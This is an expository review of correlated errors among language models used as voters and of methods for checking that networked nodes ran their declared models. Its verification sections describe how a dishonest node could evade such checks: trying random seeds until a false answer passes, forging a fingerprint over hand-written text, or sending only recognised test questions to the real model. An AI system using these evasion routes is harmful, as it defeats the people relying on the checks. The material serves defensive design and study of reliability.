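Engineers had met the same problem in ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write their own version of a program from the same specification, and a voter picks the output that most versions produce. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the million tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests,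 about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some students had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results when numbers have limited precision. Programs with different mistakes can also fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard, and two programs written separately each fail on a random 10% of those and on no others. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs, and both fail together on 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

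Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the students in the experiment had used casual methods and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it. His group's later experiment had counted identical faults but not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had meanwhile tested 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption of independence.

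Knight and Leveson rejected independence for only one program, and they did not claim that voting was useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students, using the original specification, models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs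 calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. However, one very bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, which would be about 173 without it. Voting reliably removed the errors that only this program made, but it could not remove errors that programs shared. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, about as often as a typical program with the circle mistake.

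### How often language models err together

Researchers have measured how often language models are wrong on the same question and how often they then give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the second measurement for 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and for 71 models answering 14,042 questions on another, Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on Helm, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

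When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, but accuracy mattered more on Helm. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, sharing a company adds about 2 percentage points to agreement, while two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74% of their joint errors, 13 points more than an average pair. Agreement can also be high between models from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

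Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two questions in one measure. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure compares their observed agreement c with the agreement e expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (c − e)/(1 − e).

Two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of the questions. If they agree on 87%, κ is about 0.3. Goel and colleagues use the probabilities that models assign to each option, so a near-tie counts differently from a confident choice.

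They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which limit the number of possible wrong answers.

Later measurements with newer models point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. (In the four-model example it is 0.47.) A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ among n voters into a number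 of independent votes:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For Kohli's nine models, the result is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The reported totals imply that all nine chose the same wrong label on 29 of those 51, so a unanimous vote was right only 91% of the time. However, the correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and people disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

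### Whether stronger or more varied models help

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared strong and weak models on the same task. Each model picked the better response in each of 400 pairs, so two models that were both wrong about a pair always agreed. The strong models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Group | Average accuracy (%) | Error correlation | Independent votes | Majority accuracy (%) |
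|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0 |
| All eleven | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

By these figures, more capable models fail together less often because they fail less often overall. Two of the small models were both wrong on about 16% of pairs, and two of the three strongest on about 5%. But when one of the strongest was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the small ones. Agreement among the strongest models is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than their individual accuracy would suggest. Some of the overlap may come from wrong labels in the benchmark, since every good model would be marked wrong on a mislabeled question. Such labels would distort the results more for models that are wrong only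 8% of the time.

Among the strong models, mixing developers barely changed the error correlation, which was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models. Between a strong model and a small open one it was 0.07, so adding the small models doubled the number of independent votes. Adding them did not produce the most accurate majority, because the small models were often wrong. The rise from 90.0% to 91.5% may also be partly due to ties, which counted as errors and can occur with six voters but not with eleven. On a second dataset, about safety, the strong models lost most of their advantage and the mixed group did best, with 71% against 68% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

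Other results suggest that variety helps by an amount that is hard to predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. The gain depended mostly on which models they combined. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

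Using different models also doesn't protect against a false document that they all read. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* treats models that rely on the same search index or sensor as a group that can fail together, even if different companies built them. Malkhi and Reiter's lists of servers that might fail together could include these groups, but a designer would have to know where each model gets its evidence.

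### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on the opposite assumption. The system splits a business task, such as checking an invoice, into small steps and has five inexpensive models carry out each one. A program groups answers with similar meanings and takes the largest group. If the vote is too divided, the system collects more answers, up to 13. Using models that are each wrong 5% of the time, Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps, which is the target of the Six Sigma method in manufacturing.

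The paper treats wrong answers as crash faults and concludes that 2f + 1 models are enough to tolerate f errors, instead of 3f + 1. But a crashed node sends nothing, and in protocols designed for crashes, every message that arrives is correct, whereas a model's wrong answer looks like any other reply. If models' errors were crashes, voting would be unnecessary, because the first reply would always be right.

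Another justification for 2f + 1 nodes is that one trusted program collects and counts all the answers in this system, so f + 1 matching right answers always outvote f wrong ones. PBFT needs more nodes because it has no trusted counter and cannot wait for every node to reply. Outvoting f wrong answers takes the same number of right ones whether the wrong answers are mistakes or lies, so the number of nodes doesn't depend on Patel and colleagues' argument that models' errors are not malicious.

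The reliability figures depend on errors being independent. According to an appendix, they are calculated from the binomial formula rather than counted from observed errors. For five models, the formula gives an error rate of 0.116%, as Patel and colleagues report. For 13 models, it gives about one error per million, so the figure of 3.4 per million is the target rather than the result.

The formula for 13 votes also does not describe a system that starts with five and adds more only if the result is unclear. Even with independent errors, at least four of the first five answers will be wrong about 30 times in a million. If those wrong answers match, the vote looks decisive and the system collects no more.

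Correlation makes a much larger difference. Patel and colleagues include a formula for it, in which a share ρ of cases makes all the models right or wrong together:

error rate = (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × (error rate of one model).

The paper reports a correlation of 0.08 between different model families. With a 5% error rate per model, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. The paper's claim that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99 is an algebraic mistake, because the expression it uses gives the share of cases that must be independent. With 13 models, the largest correlation that meets the target is about 0.00005.

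Voting could still be worthwhile. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the same formula gives an error rate of about 2%, which is lower than 5% but thousands of times the target. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the models share.

### What weights do to shared errors

Weights help when some models are known to be clearly more reliable than others. The standard rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy, and assumes that the models err independently. If the best models share their errors, their votes partly duplicate each other, and the rule gives them too much combined weight.

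In a hypothetical network of five models answering a yes-or-no question, three are wrong 10% of the time and share half of their errors, as in the earlier example. The other two are wrong 20% of the time, independently. The rule gives the first three a weight of 0.235 each and the other two 0.148 each. The first three then hold 0.704 of the total weight, more than two-thirds, so they can approve an answer alone. With equal votes, they would hold 0.6 and need a fourth model to agree.

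| Outcome | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer approved | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong answer approved | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| No decision | 12% | 6% |

With the weights, the group reaches a decision more often. The share of right answers rises slightly, but the share of wrong answers nearly triples. The weights also satisfy the one-third condition for any single faulty model, so checking only the weights would not reveal the problem.

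Better weights can recover only part of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kohli tried weighting by accuracy and a method that estimates each model's typical errors. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority vote and a vote among models with independent errors. Another approach limits the combined weight of similar models. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, has each model family vote internally and then counts one vote per family. This helps mainly when one family is much larger than the others and every family is right more often than not. Grouping by family would miss much of the overlap among the strongest models, because those from different companies often make the same errors.

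WBFT's ratings could make the concentration worse. Models favour their own answers, and Goel and colleagues found that they also favour models that make similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a judge that believes a wrong answer marks it as right when another model gives it. A WBFT leader that updates its quality scores from the followers' answers would therefore tend to give more weight to models that share its misconceptions.

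Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of questions with trusted answers, which can show how accurate each model is and which models fail together. A network could then lower the combined weight of models that share errors, provided the questions resemble those users will ask.

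## Comparing and verifying model outputs in practice

Most measurements of shared error use multiple-choice questions, where a program can easily check whether two models gave the same answer. Free text is harder to compare, so a PBFT client could wait forever for honest models to return matching replies. A network also needs to verify that each node ran its declared model, because a model's rating means little if another model wrote the answer.

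### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks among the high-scoring ones at random. Nodes can reproduce these random picks by sharing a seed, the number a program uses to generate its random numbers. They can also set the temperature to 0, which makes the software always pick the token with the highest score.

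A language model's output can vary between runs because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, such a small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text can then differ too.

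The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the arithmetic according to the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason answers vary at temperature 0. The lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

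The most common answer appeared only 78 times. If four nodes' answers varied in the same way, three or more would be identical less than 2.5% of the time, even though all four nodes ran the same model and none was faulty. Short answers would match much more often.

A model's answer to the same request can also vary when no other users' requests are running. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, ran one request by itself four times on an Nvidia H100 chip and got two different answers. In one case, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put another token ahead of it. The variation stopped when they turned off one component of Nvidia's software.

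Different chips also do the arithmetic differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

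Cooper and colleagues also found a simpler cause. The standard template for Llama 3.2 adds the current date to the prompt, so tests that ran past midnight compared answers to different prompts. A network with nodes in several time zones could have this problem every day.

### Making every node produce the same text

One remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the relevant kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a chip, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. The new kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the load. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

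LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar method. The method also lets users set a seed for each request, so that answers are reproducible at temperatures above 0. LMSYS recommends this mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. The slowdown can be larger on a busy server. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs reproducible output can cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch must use the slower kernels.

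Newer systems keep the fast kernels and control the shape of the batch instead. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in fixed-size batches, filling empty places with dummy entries. This was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant kernels, but with only one active request, it became slower than those kernels once the batch had more than 64 places. A small voting network that handles one question at a time would be close to this worst case.

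BlockLock fixes the batch shape only for requests that need protection. Qi and colleagues report that one version took 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch. Its guarantee holds only while the batch size and the rest of the setup stay the same.

Deterministic modes do not always produce identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, in four configurations. With Llama 3.1 8B, three configurations passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed at least some comparisons in every kind of test. The tests compared exact token scores, so some of these differences might not have changed the text.

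Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they used proof-checking software to verify its design. Their guarantee covers only a single setup and does not extend across different chips or software versions. They also point out that a deterministic program can still be wrong, as one that always returned zeros would be.

Networks whose members own different machines need a stronger guarantee, that results match across hardware. Cooper and colleagues obtained identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips for a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but they did not fix the order of operations in the remaining parts. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole-number arithmetic and reports identical output scores on two processor families. Using whole numbers can alter the model slightly.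 In one test, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 509 of 512 positions.

If runs are identical, a client can again rely on matching replies, as in PBFT. But every honest node must then run the same model with the same settings, so the network loses the variety that might have exposed a mistake. Such replication protects against broken or dishonest machines but not against the model's own errors. It also excludes closed models unless the companies that run them offer reproducible output.

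### Matching fields instead of sentences

A network can keep using different models if they fill in structured fields instead of writing free text. For a dividend, for example, each model enters the amount, the currency and the payment date. Ordinary code converts the entries to a standard format and compares them exactly.

This works for facts that fit into a form, but the designer has to decide in advance which facts matter. A condition such as "subject to shareholder approval" disappears if the form has no field for it. So do explanations and doubts, which might have helped a reader notice an error.

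Voting on each field separately can also create a record that no model proposed:

| Model | Amount | Currency | Payment date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | USD | 3 March |
| B | 0.50 | EUR | 4 March |
| C | 0.45 | EUR | 3 March |
| Majority | 0.50 | EUR | 3 March |

The combined record is right if each model made one mistake, which is a strength of the method. But fields such as amount and currency often depend on one another. If the announcement offers a choice between 0.50 dollars and 0.45 euros, the combined record lists a payment of 0.50 euros, which was never offered. Voting on whole records avoids this error, but it would produce no decision here because all three records differ.

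Models that agree on most individual fields can still have frequent disputes about whole records. If they agree on 99% of fields, each record has 20 fields, and disputes arise independently, about 18% of records will contain at least one dispute.

Comparing outputs by field reduces the effect of rounding but does not remove it. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests to write function calls, which are structured commands to other software. Two of the calls changed when the batch shape changed.

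### Letting the voters decide what matches

When the answer has to be free text, the voters can judge whether two answers mean the same thing. This keeps both the variety of models and the full answer, but the voters' judgement can also be wrong. A voter might treat "take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets with food unless you use warfarin" as equivalent, although leaving out the exception could harm a patient.

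Unlike exact matching, judged equivalence is also not always transitive, so answer A can be judged equivalent to B, and B to C, while A and C are judged different. Suppose three models recommend doses of 5, 6 and 7 milligrams, and each accepts any proposal within 1 milligram of its own. If the leader proposes 6, all three models accept it. If the leader proposes 5, the model that recommended 7 rejects it. The choice of leader can therefore determine whether the group reaches a decision, even when the models' recommendations stay the same.

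The network can still ensure that everyone records the same answer. Each voter compares its own answer with the leader's, then signs a digest of the leader's exact text. As usual, quorum overlap prevents two different texts from being accepted for the same place in the record, provided no honest node approves both. An auditor can later check the signatures but may not be able to reproduce the voters' judgements, whereas an exact comparison of two fields gives the same result every time.

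In WBFT, a follower may approve an answer that contradicts its own, so a yes vote is not a judgement that the two answers are equivalent. The number of yes votes therefore doesn't show how many models reached the same conclusion independently.

### What signatures and hash chains prove

A valid signature shows that someone with a node's private key approved a particular text, but not where the text came from. The node's owner could have promised to use Claude Opus 5 and run a much cheaper model instead, or typed the answer by hand.

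A hash chain protects the order and content of a record. Each entry includes the digest of the entry before it, so if someone changes entry 5, it no longer matches the digest in entry 6. Someone who controls the only copy could still recalculate entry 6 and everything after it. To detect this, readers need independent copies, like those that WBFT's models keep of one another's chains, or a signed digest of the latest entry.

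The chain preserves answers whether or not they are true. It also doesn't show what a node left out, so a node could ask its model the same question ten times and choose a single answer to record.

Providers of the same model give noticeably different results, sometimes without any dishonesty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of Kimi K2 providers in which some providers' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. It also mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

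A client can check for a substituted model just by sending questions and reading the replies. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the distribution of a model's one-token answers with that of a reference copy, such as the developer's own service. The client has to trust the reference, and a dishonest provider might recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

### Running the model again

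A verifier that has the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can repeat the computation. If honest runs always produce identical output, any difference is evidence of a fault. *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes by checking whether the outputs are equal. If honest runs still varied, this check could make an honest node look dishonest.

The verifier may not need the same hardware as the server. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced results exactly by imitating several Nvidia chips in software. This method requires a record of details such as how the server batched the requests. The pattern of rounding errors is then useful evidence, because it depends on the hardware and software that produced the answer.

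Checking a text can be faster than generating it, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them at once instead of one after another. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. But processing the tokens together changes the order of the arithmetic, which can change the scores. When Qin and colleagues compared the two methods in ordinary vLLM, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B were identical in only 53 of 384 cases. An exact check therefore requires either software that gives the same result both ways or generating the text again token by token.

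Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem with Token-DiFR, a method that allows small differences. The provider and the verifier use the same seed, so they add the same random numbers to the token scores before choosing the highest. The verifier then computes which token it would have chosen at each position. More than 98% of the tokens match. For the rest, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scored below its own choice and averages the results over many tokens.

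With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a full model from one with four-bit weights. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one Qwen model, the method had difficulty telling a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0 when the honest examples came from two types of chip.

Averages are better at catching a lasting fault than at catching one altered word. If "yes" and "no" have nearly equal scores, a provider can choose whichever it prefers, and the choice will look like rounding error. The provider also must not choose the random seed, because if a model gives a false answer one time in 20, a hostile node can get one by trying about 20 seeds. That answer will pass the check because the promised model did produce it.

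### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A verifier can compare the numbers the model computes internally instead of the tokens it outputs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) uses the model's last layer, which produces 4,096 numbers for each token in Llama 3.1 8B. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 numbers furthest from zero, because rounding affects them least. It stores their positions and values as a polynomial whose curve passes through all 128 points. This fingerprint takes up 258 bytes.

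TOPLOC's verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the results with the 128 numbers in the provider's fingerprint. It allows up to 38 of them to differ in exponent, which gives a number's approximate size, and also limits the finer differences. In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When the provider secretly changed the prompt, at least 67 did. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests or in those that used a different model. Making the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

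The fingerprint shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could generate the text with a cheaper model and use the expensive one only to make the fingerprint. In a voting network, the operator of a hostile node could write "Sydney" by hand, run the promised model over that answer and attach a fingerprint that passes the check.

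Ong and colleagues also warn that slight changes to the prompt or the weights are harder to detect than the large changes they tested. Eight-bit numbers looked so similar to the usual 16-bit ones that a reliable check might require the same hardware and software on both sides. Karvonen and colleagues developed a different fingerprint that detects four-bit weights from two tokens, but it cannot establish who wrote the text either.

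### Trusted hardware and mathematical proofs

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program loaded there, and a client can check the statement before sending a question. EigenAI's design includes such an environment. The client doesn't have to repeat the computation, but it has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to attack. The statement covers only what the protected area loaded, so if the program inside forwards questions to an outside service, the statement doesn't show which model that service ran.

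A provider can prove mathematically that a specified calculation gave a certain result. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the calculation or trusting the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof also hides private data, such as the weights of a closed model.

Such proofs are still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. At one proof per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Ong and colleagues, however, give 803 seconds as the time needed to check a proof.

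Proving a whole text at once could take much less time. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) found that increasing the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time for a small model only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because most of the work depends on the model's weights. Proving 12 requests together took 182 seconds, less than a sixth of the estimated time for 12 separate proofs.

Lim and Yong reduce the work further by proving only part of the computation. The provider divides the computation into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass between them, so it cannot change those numbers later. It then proves the first and last chunks and a random sample of the others. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, they proved five of 163 chunks in about 21 minutes on a machine with two terabytes of memory. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights.

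This check would usually miss a single false chunk. Apart from the two ends, it tests three of 161 chunks, so it has a 1.9% chance of testing the false one. Lim and Yong calculate that 37 independent checks of the same corrupted computation would give an even chance of finding it. A provider that can predict the sample could also try different false computations until the sample misses the fault. Each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds for the small model GPT-2. An outside source therefore has to choose the sample after the provider has committed to its numbers.

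The proof also applies to a whole-number version of the model. This version's most likely next token matched the original's at about 85% of positions in a test text, so even a valid proof could confirm an answer the original model would not have given. Lim and Yong's software does not hide the weights, so it is not a zero-knowledge system.

In a voting network, these methods could expose a node that swaps its model or alters the output, but not a mistake by a node that runs its model correctly, because the computation would pass every check.

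### Chainlink's corporate-actions pilots

Financial companies have tried using agreement among models to extract the details of corporate actions, which are events such as dividends, share splits and mergers. These details suit structured fields, but companies announce them in documents with no common format, so banks and fund managers have to extract them. In *SIBOS 2025*, a presentation for Chainlink, Nazarov (2025) puts the cost of corporate actions at more than $58 billion a year and reports that 75% of firms still recheck the data by hand.

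Chainlink runs oracle networks, groups of computers that supply outside data to programs on blockchains. Chainlink's *Transforming Asset Servicing With AI, Oracles, and Blockchains* describes the first phase of a project with eight market participants, including Euroclear, Swift and UBS. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic extracted data from announcements, and the oracle network published the data on blockchains as a common record. Chainlink's announcement of the results, carried by Markets Media, names Avalanche, ZKsync and Hyperledger Besu as the blockchain partners.

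Chainlink presented the second phase in September 2025 at Sibos, Swift's annual conference. Chainlink's *Sibos 2025* reports that 24 financial institutions took part, including Swift, Euroclear, UBS and the American clearing company DTCC. According to Nazarov's presentation, Chainlink's software compared the output of several models and sought agreement on each field. It then turned the confirmed data into messages in a standard banking format and sent them to Swift's network, while another Chainlink service passed the same data to blockchains.

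The trade publication PostTrade 360 also describes people or organisations acting as "attestors", who checked the data's accuracy, and "contributors", who supplied missing fields. It reports nearly 100% agreement among the models. This figure comes from the operators, and the press coverage repeats their account without independent testing.

Near-total agreement is plausible, because the models read the same document and it states many of the fields directly. But the figure doesn't show how often the agreed data was right. If an announcement gives a payment date as 03/04/2026, every model might read it as 4 March when the company meant 3 April. An attestor might catch the mistake, and the final record would then be right even though the models were wrong. To judge the models, one would need to know how many fields the attestors corrected after the models had agreed.

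The pilots therefore show that institutions could connect several models to existing financial networks and get them to agree on structured data. They are weak evidence about hostile models, since the reported agreement rate does not come from a test where some models were set up to mislead the others.

### What a log of votes can measure

A complete log would let an operator calculate how often the models agree, how many cases go to human review, how long decisions take and what they cost. The operator could also see whether one model dissents unusually often or two models almost never disagree. These figures help to run the system, and independent observers with access to the log could check them.

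Disagreement between models can also be used to calculate a minimum error rate. Suppose two models fill in fields that each have exactly one right value, and they disagree on 2% of them. At least one model must be wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 1%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit, because both models could be wrong on any of the fields where they agree.

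Setting an upper limit on the error rate requires facts from outside the vote. An auditor can check dividend records against the original announcements and the payments that followed. If 300 randomly chosen records contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 1%. A disputed contract or a choice between two treatments may have no document that settles it. A second panel of models could review the decision, but overturning it would show only that the panels disagreed.
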